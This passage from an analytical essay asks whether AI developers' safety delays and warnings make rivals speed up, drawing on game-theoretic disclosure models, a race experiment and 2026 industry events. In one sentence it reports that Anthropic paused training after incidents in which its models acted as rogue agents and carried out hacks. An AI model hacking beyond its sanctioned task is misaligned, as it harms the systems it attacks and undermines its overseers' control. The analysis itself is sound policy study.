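But OpenAI had launched the programme two months earlier, on 5 February, with $10 million in usage credits for defenders (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The same day, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Altman called the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI therefore had its own reasons for expanding the programme as its models improved.

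In its report on the Mythos launch, Axios also said that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and would offer it to a small set of companies through the same programme. Axios cited an unnamed source and added the information in an update without giving the time, so it may not have appeared on launch day. If the information is right, OpenAI must have started work on the model well before Anthropic's announcement in April, because developers take months to train and test a leading model.

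A short gap between two announcements is weak evidence that one caused the other, especially when both companies make such announcements often. In the first fifteen weeks of 2026, OpenAI launched the access programme, introduced a tool called Codex Security, and then widened the programme. At that rate of one announcement every five weeks, a randomly chosen date has about a one in five chance of being followed by an announcement within a week.

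The timing doesn't rule out a response either. Anthropic's draft post about Mythos leaked in late March, so OpenAI had closer to three weeks than one, which may be long enough to adjust an existing model or bring forward an announcement. As Ding points out, it's impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. Better evidence would have to come from inside OpenAI, such as records that it moved a training run forward in April or transferred staff from other projects, along with messages explaining why.

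Even if OpenAI did widen access because of Mythos, that would not amount to pursuit, which means faster research. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a more permissive version of a model that OpenAI already had, and giving it to more defenders does not make the next model arrive sooner. The decision matters for other reasons. Wider access may have increased the risk of misuse, since a larger group of users is harder to vet, or reduced risk by helping people fix more software.

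If OpenAI was responding to anything, it may just have been competing for customers. Security companies and large software makers were choosing whose models to build into their products, and Anthropic had just signed up eleven prominent partners. Revenue from these sales could eventually pay for more research, but the effect would be slow and hard to trace.

### A rumour about mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI openly described responding to news about a competitor. The news was about mathematics, and nobody involved had withheld a model for safety reasons.

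The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

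OpenAI wrote that it heard rumours on 1 September that others had solved two Millennium problems, and that it began its effort the same day. It set an unreleased model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. Groups of agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. The agents had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reported that the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 and cost millions of dollars.

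The rumour exaggerated work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof. It had spent heavily because of a false belief about what others had done, and then achieved the result it thought they already had. This supports the point that a mistaken inference can drive research effort just as a correct one can.

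The rumour seems to have mattered mainly because it suggested that such problems were within reach. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said "We didn't expect it to solve any", so the company was apparently not confident before it started. OpenAI probably would have tried the problems eventually, since it also cited a "step change" in the performance of the model, which it had been training since 28 August. The rumour may have brought the attempt forward by days or months, and there is no good way to tell which.

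There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI learned more than the rumour. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's statement that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about his work with Alpöge had reached it. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster said he got no answer when he asked a second time whether the model had trained on them. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before the pair published it, and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If any of their ideas did reach the model, the episode would be a weaker example of rivals reacting only to the news that something is possible, because OpenAI would also have had some information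 about their method.

Either way, a leading developer can react to unconfirmed news about a competitor within a day. But this reaction was unusually easy, because OpenAI already had the model and only had to try it on new problems. Developing a better model faster takes much longer to arrange, since the developer has to find chips, change its training plans and move researchers off other work. The episode is therefore good evidence that developers are sensitive to news of progress, but poor evidence of how much a warning would accelerate the next generation of models.

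OpenAI's response to the rumour is not evidence of how rivals react to caution, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had not finished writing up their results and had not issued a warning. Rivals might respond the same way to a developer's announcement that it is withholding a model if they read it as news of progress, but they might also take the warning seriously and slow down. OpenAI's response cannot show which effect would be larger.

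### Falling behind in the laboratory

Experiments can separate influences that occur together in real life. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports a test in which pairs of strangers played rival technology companies.

The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid slightly more in the round itself. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

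Only the winner risked losing everything at the end of the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending up with nothing from the game. Both players could see each other's previous choice, progress and risk.

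The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis run after these failures. In one of the two fullest statistical models, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In the other full model, which left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113).

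Both estimates also apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. For other situations, the coefficients in the first of these models add up to quite different effects.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | +8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | −16% |
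| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

After choosing Unsafe, players who were behind were less likely to choose it again than players who were ahead. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time, so having just chosen it was the more common situation. In the simpler models, which estimate a single effect for all situations, being behind was associated with slightly less Unsafe play. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" overstates these results.

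The opponent's last move was a better predictor. When a player had just chosen Safe and the two players were an average distance apart, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 84%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs playing more aggressively than others throughout, the increase in odds was about 33% and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs that were aggressive from the start.

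Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their game is short and highly simplified, and that it leaves out reputation, regulation and harm to anyone except the player who took the risk. People playing for £2 may also behave differently from companies, where boards, investors and safety staff can argue about a decision for weeks. Players can go faster only by choosing Unsafe, whereas a real company might try to catch up by buying more chips or dropping another product. The experiment therefore cannot show whether trying to catch up would make a company's work less safe.

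If the imitation is real, players were also more likely to choose Safe after seeing an opponent choose it. That is more like the companies that followed OpenAI's schedule for GPT-2 than like rivals trying to catch up. But players could see exactly how far ahead their opponent was, so a Safe move gave them no reason to suspect hidden progress, whereas Anthropic's rivals had to guess how far ahead it was when it restricted Mythos.

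## A model of warnings that make rivals speed up

A developer that is unsure how far ahead a competitor is may revise its estimate when the competitor issues a safety warning. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* models this as a game between two laboratories that each make one decision. Ding uses the model to work out why a laboratory would publish evidence of danger if a rival may speed up as a result, and whether such warnings make an accident more or less likely.

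### Two laboratories and one warning

Laboratory A has been testing its model for dangerous capabilities. Unlike outsiders, it knows whether its progress is advanced (H, for high) or not (L, for low), and whether the tests have produced verifiable evidence of a hazard. "Advanced" means that A has passed a technical milestone but that its competitor, Laboratory B, could still catch up in time to win customers. Both kinds of project can produce verifiable evidence of a hazard, but advanced ones do so more often.

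If A has the evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. If it has none, it must stay silent, because a warning must include proof. The warning proves that the hazard exists but contains no performance figures or technical instructions. Publishing also burdens A, for instance with the work of having the finding checked and removing details that attackers could use. The size of this burden varies from case to case, and only A knows it.

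When defenders see the warning, they patch the vulnerable software or tighten access to it. B also sees the warning and decides whether to keep to its research plan or speed up, for example by starting a training run earlier.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Ding's example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a project produces evidence of a hazard | 0.2 |
| *q* | Chance that A is advanced if there is a hazard | 0.7 |
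| *q*₀ | Chance that A is advanced if there is no hazard | 0.1 |
| v_H, v_L | B's commercial gain from accelerating when A is advanced, and when it is not | 10 and 0 |
| *c* | B's cost of accelerating, including the ordinary risk of an accident | 3 |
| *h* | B's extra expected loss from rushing when the hazard is real | 3 |
| *b* | A's gain from warning, before costs | varies |
| *k* | A's cost of publishing the warning | anything from 0 to *C* = 12 |
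| K_H, K_L | A's loss if B accelerates, when A is advanced, and when it is not | 3 and 1 |

The units are arbitrary, and Ding chose the values for illustration. B's payoff from accelerating is its commercial gain minus *c*, and also minus *h* if the hazard is real. A's payoff from warning is *b* − *k*, minus K_H or K_L if B accelerates.

Most of the results follow from two assumptions about A's lead. B gains more by accelerating when A is advanced (v_H > v_L), and A loses more from B's acceleration when it has a lead to protect (K_H > K_L). Both are reasonable if B can still catch up.

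Unlike in the rest of the debate about cautious decisions, A never delays or restricts a product and can only withhold a finding. The model is therefore about public warnings. It measures the risk of an accident but doesn't show whether a capability arrives earlier or later.

### When the rival accelerates

With no news from A, B prefers to keep to its plan. About 22% of all projects are advanced, so the commercial gain from accelerating averages 2.2. The cost averages 3.6, because one project in five has a hazard that adds 3 to the basic cost of 3. B would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating.

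A warning changes both sides of this calculation. It confirms the hazard, so the cost of accelerating rises to 6. It also makes B think that A is more likely to be advanced, which raises the expected commercial gain. If B now gives A a probability *m* of being advanced, accelerating is worth 10*m* − 6, so B accelerates only if *m* is at least 0.6. Ding calls this threshold *u*, and in general

*u* = (*c* + *h* − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

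Suppose a regulator published every hazard finding, so that A could not choose whether to disclose it. After seeing a finding, B would put the probability that A was advanced at *q* = 0.7. Accelerating would then be worth 1 to B, so B would accelerate. Ding proves that voluntary warnings cause pursuit only under the same condition, *q* > *u*.

If *q* were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, a finding would raise B's estimate that A was advanced from 18% to 50%. B would still keep to its plan, because its expected gain from accelerating would be 5 and its expected loss 6. If B had learned the same about A's progress without proof of a hazard, it would have accelerated, because its expected loss would have stayed at 3.6. A rival can therefore take a warning as strong evidence of capability and still not speed up. People who argue that warnings speed up the race usually leave out this possibility,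 perhaps because they assume that rivals ignore the danger.

### Why pursuit follows only some warnings

When A can choose whether to warn, B has to consider which laboratories would warn. Let *x* be the probability that B accelerates after a warning. An advanced laboratory expects to lose K_H*x* by warning, so it warns only if *k* is below *b* − K_H*x*. Since every value of *k* from 0 to *C* is equally likely, this happens with probability (*b* − K_H*x*)/*C*. The formula for a less advanced laboratory is the same with K_L in place of K_H.

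If *b* = 4 and B never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn in a third of the cases where they had evidence, and 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. But with that share, B would gain by accelerating, so it would do so.

If B always accelerated instead, advanced laboratories would warn only if publishing cost them less than 1, and other laboratories only if it cost them less than 3. Of 1,000 projects, 140 are advanced and have a hazard, and about 12 of these would lead to a warning. Another 60 have a hazard but are not advanced, and 15 of these would lead to one. Only 44% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and B would lose about 1.6 on average each time it accelerated, so it would not always accelerate either.

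The stable outcome lies between these two. B accelerates just often enough that exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which makes accelerating and waiting equally attractive. In symbols, the ratio of advanced to other senders must equal the odds at which B is indifferent:

*q*(*b* − K_H*x*) / [(1 − *q*)(*b* − K_L*x*)] = *u* / (1 − *u*).

Solving for *x* gives *x* = *b*/*b*†, where

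*b*† = K_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(K_H − K_L) / (*q* − *u*).

With the example's values, *b*† is 3 + 3.6, or 6.6. At *b* = 4, B accelerates after 4/6.6 of warnings, or 60.6%. If *b* is 6.6 or more, warning benefits advanced laboratories so much that enough of them do it even when B is certain to accelerate, so B always does.

Ding also analyses a version in which rivals have different costs of accelerating, for instance because some have spare computing power. Rivals with low costs pursue and the others don't, so no company has to decide at random whether to bring forward a training run. But A cannot tell which kind of rival it faces, so from its point of view pursuit is still a matter of chance.

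In the original version, advanced laboratories warn in 18% of the cases where they have evidence, and less advanced ones warn in 28%. When publishing lowers a laboratory's payoff by 3, a less advanced laboratory warns but an advanced one with the same evidence stays silent. A warning still raises B's estimate of the probability that A is advanced from 22% to 60%, because advanced laboratories find hazards much more often. Silence lowers the estimate only to about 20%, because most silent laboratories have nothing to report.

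### What pursuit does to the risk of an accident

Ding supposes that an industry-wide accident would harm both laboratories. In the example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, and B's acceleration raises it by 4 points. Warnings therefore reduce risk on balance as long as B accelerates after fewer than three quarters of them. With no warnings, there would be 360 accidents in every 10,000 projects.

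| A's gain from warning (*b*) | Warnings per 10,000 projects | Share followed by pursuit | Change in accidents per 10,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 80 | 11% | −2.0 |
| 2.475 | 263 | 37.5% | −3.9 |
| 4 | 424 | 60.6% | −2.4 |
| 7 | 767 | 100% | +7.7 |

At first, a higher *b* makes the industry safer, because more laboratories warn. Risk is lowest when *b* is 2.475. Beyond that, the harm from extra pursuit outweighs the benefit of extra warnings, and above 4.95 the industry would be safer with no warnings. The changes are small compared with 360 accidents, mainly because laboratories rarely warn.

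The result at *b* = 7 depends on the assumption that pursuit adds more risk than defenders can remove. If defenders lowered the probability of an accident by 5 percentage points instead of 3, warnings would make the industry safer even if pursuit were certain. The protective effect might well be larger for a flaw that defenders can patch in a week, and it might be close to zero for a general danger that nobody knows how to fix.

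Under the example's original numbers, the result is worse than in any row of the table when the regulator publishes every finding. It would publish 2,000 findings per 10,000 projects, B would accelerate after all of them, and there would be 20 more accidents. Voluntary warnings do less harm partly because B knows that advanced laboratories are more reluctant to send them.

Pursuit also rises while the mix of laboratories issuing warnings barely changes. In the first three rows, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and in the last row 61% do. A higher *b* tempts more advanced laboratories to warn, but B then accelerates more often, which deters enough of them to keep the share at the level where B is indifferent. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see more of them, from nearly the same mix of laboratories, while the chance of pursuit after each one rose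 from 11% to 61%. The share stays constant only if all rivals have the same costs, and otherwise rises slightly.

### A guarantee, and what weakens it

In the table's first row, A gains from warning only because it wants to avoid an accident. A would lose 25 in an accident, and a warning lowers the chance of one by 3 percentage points, so *b* is 0.75. Ding proves that in this case voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident whatever the other numbers are.

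A warning costs A the expense of publishing it and, if B accelerates, part of its lead. If A warns anyway, it must expect to gain something in return, and the only possible gain is a lower chance of the accident. So the protection from defenders must be greater than the danger from pursuit. Write L_A for A's loss in an accident, σ for the reduction in risk from defenders, *d* for the increase from pursuit, *J* for the commercial part of A's loss when B accelerates, and *s* for any outside reward. A warns only if

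L_A(σ − *dx*) ≥ *k* + *Jx* − *s*.

With no outside reward, the right-hand side is positive for practically every laboratory that warns, so σ must be greater than *dx*. This proof holds even if B is irrational, but it requires A to forecast correctly how defenders and B will respond. A laboratory that overestimated the defenders could raise the risk despite good intentions. The proof also requires the accident to be shared. Ding points out that a warning might protect A's own users while the pursuit it causes endangers people whose losses A ignores.

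The guarantee covers only warnings that laboratories actually send, and at *b* = 0.75 only about 4% of laboratories with evidence publish it. In a second possible outcome, none do. If B took any warning as proof that A was advanced, it would certainly accelerate. Even a less advanced laboratory would then lose 1, more than the 0.75 it could gain by warning. Ding argues that this silence would be fragile, because the laboratory with the most reason to warn is one with little lead to lose, and B should realise this and not be alarmed.

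A warns too seldom because it doesn't count B's losses, which at 100 are four times A's own, so an outside reward for warning can help. The best reward in the example is 1.725, more than twice A's own interest in preventing the accident. Once the reward passes 4.2, warnings increase the risk of an accident, but laboratories still send them to collect the reward.

Ding's examples of outside rewards are publicity, direct subsidies and legal protection for companies that comply with reporting rules. Ding doesn't discuss share prices, but one can infer from the model that a rise in the developer's share price would also count. If a developer expects its shares to rise when it warns, its willingness to warn is no longer proof that the warning makes the world safer.

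The rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November suggests how large such a reward could be. The delay can plausibly explain no more than the 7% rise at the opening, which added about $86 billion to the company's market value. That gain could have influenced the decision to delay only if Anthropic expected it. The reward can also be negative. Some of Anthropic's private investors reportedly wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, and a warning made despite such pressure is stronger evidence that the developer expects it to reduce risk.

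The guarantee fits the Claude Mythos Preview announcement better than it fits the November delay. Anthropic's April announcement concerned specific flaws, which software makers could confirm and patch. Postponing a training run gives defenders nothing to patch, so it can reduce risk only through what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

### Investors and an opponent

In Ding's model, A's reward for warning is the same no matter how impressive the warning makes A look. But investors would pay more for shares in a developer they believed was further ahead. Ding's model descends from one in Wagenhofer (1990), *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent*, in which a firm's public statements reach both investors and a competitor. Suijs (1999) restates Wagenhofer's model compactly in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*.

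The firm knows its value and may reveal it truthfully or say nothing. It wants investors to value it highly, but an opponent will take an action that harms the firm, such as entering its market, if it believes the firm is worth more than some threshold. As in Milgrom's model, there is always an equilibrium in which the firm always reveals its value. For some thresholds and costs, there is also an equilibrium in which the firm stays silent when its value is either low or moderately high.

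Suppose the firm's value could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability, the opponent attacks if it expects the firm to be worth more than 70, and an attack costs the firm 50. One possible outcome is that the firm stays silent if it is worth less than 40 or between 70 and 90. Silent firms are worth 40 on average, so investors pay 40 and the opponent doesn't attack. A firm worth 80 would get 80 − 50 = 30 if it revealed its value, so it prefers to stay silent and be valued at 40. A firm worth 95 reveals its value and is left with 45 after the attack.

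In this example, a strong firm can hide by staying silent, but only because weak firms stay silent too. If no weak firms stayed silent, the opponent would know that a silent firm was worth attacking. Likewise, an AI developer can hide a strong model only if outsiders believe that a developer without one would behave the same way.

Suijs adds a fixed cost of disclosure, as in Verrecchia's model, and shows that the firm then never reveals everything, however small the cost. For some parameter values, weak firms pay to prove that they are weak because this keeps the opponent away. Similarly, an AI developer might publish a model's mediocre scores alongside a warning so that competitors don't panic, but investors would read the scores too.

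Ding in effect replaced Wagenhofer's investors with defenders. In Ding's model, A doesn't want to look strong, but it warns even though warning makes it look strong. Adding investors would give A another reason to warn, and that reason would be stronger the more advanced they thought A was. The advanced laboratories that now keep quiet for fear that rivals will pursue them might then warn too. This happens in a related accounting study that Ding cites, by Heinle and colleagues (2025). In that study, a firm's short-term earnings forecasts also indicate its long-term prospects and attract rivals, but firms with better prospects still have more reason to publish them.

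The market's reaction and the rivals' reaction are hard to treat separately. If investors reward warnings, more developers will warn, including more of the advanced ones, and rivals will have more reason to speed up.

### More rivals, mistaken rivals and published scores

Anthropic has several serious competitors rather than the single rival A faces, but adding rivals changes Ding's results less than one might expect. Suppose there are three identical rivals, that A's losses add up when more than one accelerates, and that each rival's gain from catching up is unaffected by the others. Advanced laboratories would be more afraid to warn, so each rival would find accelerating less attractive and do it less often. At *b* = 4, the expected number of rivals accelerating after a warning would stay at 0.606. The main difference is that more than one rival may accelerate when the reward is large,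 so the risk can rise further than with a single rival.

The assumption that B is sophisticated is more doubtful. B works out that advanced laboratories are reluctant to warn, so it lowers its estimate from 70% to 60%. A less careful rival might treat each warning like one of the regulator's findings, stay at 70%, and always accelerate. At *b* = 4, there would then be 2.7 more accidents per 10,000 projects instead of 2.4 fewer, and the rival would lose money on average. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that compete to deploy a dangerous military technology and must trade safety against performance. In that model, overestimating a rival can lead a state to put too much into performance, which makes a disaster more likely.

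Ding leaves out benchmark results to isolate what a rival can infer from the warning alone. If published scores have already shown B that A is advanced, accelerating is worth about 5.1 to B before any warning and 4 after a warning confirms the hazard. B accelerates in both cases, but the warning makes accelerating slightly less attractive.

Mythos was a similar case, because Anthropic published test results with its warning. If any rivals sped up, the scores were probably the main reason. A developer worried about this could have issued the same warning with fewer scores. Those unrelated to hacking, such as the one on the mathematical olympiad, did not help defenders.

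### Leads that rivals cannot catch

In Ding's model, laboratory B tries harder when it learns that laboratory A is advanced. Economists who study patent races often find that a firm tries less hard when it learns its rival is ahead. Ding acknowledges that if A's lead were insurmountable, v_H would be smaller than v_L and news of A's progress would discourage B. Advanced laboratories would then have an extra reason to warn, because a warning would slow their competitor down.

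*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) analyses two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. At every moment, each firm chooses how much effort to put into research, and more effort makes a breakthrough more likely. If the firms know each other's progress, a firm with no breakthroughs reduces its effort when its rival makes one, while a firm with one breakthrough increases its effort when its rival also makes its first. For firms that value future profits as much as present ones, Kocourek's equations imply that effort falls by about 30% in the first case and rises by about 76% in the second.

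Kocourek then let firms hide a breakthrough or prove it without giving away any technology. A firm benefits from revealing a breakthrough only when its rival is probably behind and unlikely to catch up soon. It reveals the breakthrough at once if the research is so difficult that a firm with no competitor would expect to earn less than about 26% of the patent's value. If that share is above about 35%, the firm never reveals it, because its rival will probably catch up soon and then try harder. Between these levels, each firm would prefer the other to reveal first.

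According to Ding, a 2026 version of this paper by Kocourek and Kováč describes when such news discourages a rival from continuing. Ding also cites Shao and colleagues (2026), who studied milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the firm's lead has grown. Feasibility encourages the rival but the bigger lead discourages it, and firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, found that a leading firm may publish results even though they help its rival, because publishing shows the firm's commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to quit.

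Some evidence for deterrence comes from the drug industry. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) found that companies invested less after a strong competitor disclosed that it had started an early clinical trial in the same area of medicine, and more after a weak competitor did. If AI developers behaved the same way, a warning from the leader would slow the others down.

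The comparison is imperfect because a drug company can patent its discovery, which may leave a competitor little to gain from finishing second. AI developers have no equivalent protection. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market. A developer in second place can still earn a lot of money, so it has less reason to give up. Ding's assumption that rivals can catch up therefore seems about right for the leading American developers, whom Amodei describes as rarely more than a few months apart.

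A warning may not make every rival speed up. A company that is two months behind may respond by starting its next training run sooner, while one that is two years behind may decide to use the leader's models and stop training its own. The same warning could therefore speed up the closest competitors and cause others to drop out. Companies that hope to catch up by copying may respond differently, since they benefit from the leader's progress and may have no reason to quit however far behind they are.

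## Whether the feedback loop closes

People who fear that caution speeds up AI often have a feedback loop in mind. A developer holds back a model, outsiders conclude that the model is powerful, investors offer capital on better terms, rivals work harder, and better models arrive sooner. Those models are more dangerous, which gives developers new reasons for caution, and the loop starts again. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

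| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Powerful models make caution likelier | Good for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, weak for GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Outsiders infer capability from caution | Mixed, because published test scores often told them more |
| The inference makes capital cheaper | One day's trading, mixed up with news about encryption |
| The inference makes rivals work harder | Several groups copied GPT-2, but no public record shows a leading developer moving a training run forward |
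| Money and effort bring capabilities forward | Plausible, but nobody has measured it for a cautious decision |
| Stronger models give new reasons for caution | Good |

The last link in the loop had plenty of support in 2026. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, it also became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. After OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic became the second leading laboratory to disclose a pause of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its models.

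This link can also slow AI development, because each new reason for caution can lead to another delay. The loop therefore speeds up development only if the other links outweigh the delays.

### A six-week delay, worked through

Suppose the leading developer would finish a model in week 0, and its nearest rival would reach the same capability in week 8. The leader announces a six-week delay for safety. With probability 0.6, the announcement alarms the rival, which speeds up and finishes three weeks early. Otherwise the rival keeps to its plan.

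An alarmed rival finishes in week 5, before the leader. If the rival isn't alarmed, the leader finishes first, in week 6. On average the capability arrives in week

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4.

Pursuit has cancelled 0.6 of the six weeks, so this is a fairly mild case of offset. The rival saves 1.8 weeks on average, but only a third of that affects when the capability first exists, because an alarmed rival's first two weeks of savings only bring it level with the delayed leader.

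All of the loss comes from the end of the delay. A five-week delay would lose nothing, because even an alarmed rival could not finish before week 5. The sixth week adds only 0.4 weeks on average, and waiting beyond week 8 adds nothing, so the average cannot exceed 6.2 weeks. A leader cannot hold back a capability for longer than its rivals need to reach it, even if its caution reveals nothing.

The rival would have to save more than eight weeks for the capability to arrive before week 0. Since there is a 40% chance that it doesn't react, it would have to save more than 12 weeks when it does react for the average date to fall before week 0. If the leader announces the delay in week 0, with the model finished, the rival has only eight weeks of work left and cannot save more than that. If the leader announces it 20 weeks earlier, the rival has 28 weeks left and would have to work more than 40%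 faster to finish before week 0.

### The loop's gain

The loop's strength can be expressed as its gain, the weeks of speed-up caused by each week of delay. In the worked case, the gain is 0.6/6, or 0.1. For GPT-2, replication cut about two and a half months from a delay of almost nine, a gain of roughly 0.3, although that figure is based on when outsiders could download such a model, not when the capability first existed.

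With a gain below one, caution still produces a net delay, but one shorter than the wait itself. If the gain stayed constant, a developer that wanted a net delay of six weeks would have to wait 6/(1 − gain) weeks. That is 6.7 weeks at a gain of 0.1, 12 weeks at 0.5, and 60 weeks at 0.9.

If the gain were above one, each week of delay would cause more than a week of speed-up, and a developer that delayed again to make up for the lost time would lose still more. On timing alone, it would do better to keep to its original schedule.

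The gain will vary with the length of the delay and, even more, with the size of the lead. In the worked case, the leader would have to wait 7.5 weeks to get a net delay of six, because waiting past the fifth week delays the capability only if the rival hasn't reacted. If the leader is only two weeks ahead and announces a one-week delay well in advance, and the rival reacts as before, an alarmed rival finishes a week before the original date. The capability then arrives 0.2 weeks early on average, which is a gain of 1.2. So reversal is possible even with modest pursuit, if a developer that is barely ahead loudly announces a short delay.

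These calculations cover a single model, but extra chips and staff would speed up later ones too. Suppose the six-week delay in the worked case brought the leader enough new capital to shorten every later generation by a week. The sixth model after the delayed one would then be the first to arrive on its original schedule. At one generation every six months, that would take about three years.

### Whether a higher share price buys speed

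By the time Anthropic announced the November delay, its listing on 19 November had already raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The rise in its share price on 30 November added nothing to that sum, and Anthropic could raise money from it only by selling more shares or borrowing on better terms. Newly listed companies usually promise their underwriters not to sell more shares for several months.

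Even a sale on favourable terms would make little difference. Suppose the delay caused the whole 7% rise at the opening, the rise lasted, and Anthropic later sold a stake that would have fetched $20 billion without the delay. The stake would fetch $1.4 billion more, which is 1.7% of what the listing raised. If a 1.7% larger budget made development 1.7% faster, which is a generous assumption, a six-month generation would shorten by about three days. Anthropic would need about a dozen generations to recover the 5.4 weeks lost in the worked case.

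Turning money into computing power also takes time. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, data centres need large electricity connections, and developers reserve capacity long in advance. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's TPU chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due during 2026. The computing power for a model that starts training in January 2027 probably depends mostly on deals like this one, made long before the delay. While chips are scarce, a richer developer can outbid a poorer one, but this mostly moves computing power from one company to another.

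A developer that delays a training run still has to pay for the chips it has reserved. It can use them to serve customers or do safety research, but it can also run experiments that make the postponed run more efficient. That would recover some of the lost time without any help from investors.

The cost of capital depends more on how investors feel about AI in general than on one company's delay. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. In the autumn of 2026, AI shares fell broadly, and Anthropic's fell below their offer price within days of listing. Chipmakers' shares had also fallen in September after Amodei and others called for the industry to slow down. If investors fear that caution will spread, capital could become more expensive for every developer, whereas the loop requires caution to make capital cheaper.

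A rising share price may help an AI company hire people faster than it helps the company buy chips, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares and a higher price makes their job offers more attractive. But new capital speeds up development only if the company spends it on development, and in November Anthropic was moving people away from building models. Nolan reported that the first few dozen staff it reassigned to safety and security came mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, and that they would stay in their new roles indefinitely.

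### Pressure on the cautious developer

Competition can also make a developer less cautious, which would weaken the loop at its start. The best-documented example involves Anthropic's pledge to pause.

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

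Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This argument requires only that rivals keep going during a pause, not that they speed up because of it or infer anything from it. The change is therefore good evidence that competition discourages caution, but not that caution signals capability.

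Competition was also only part of the explanation. In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest of RAND's security standards as "currently not possible".

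In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi described the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments". That is a little too strong, because an appendix to the policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If all of its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic has to match them. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong safety case or no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

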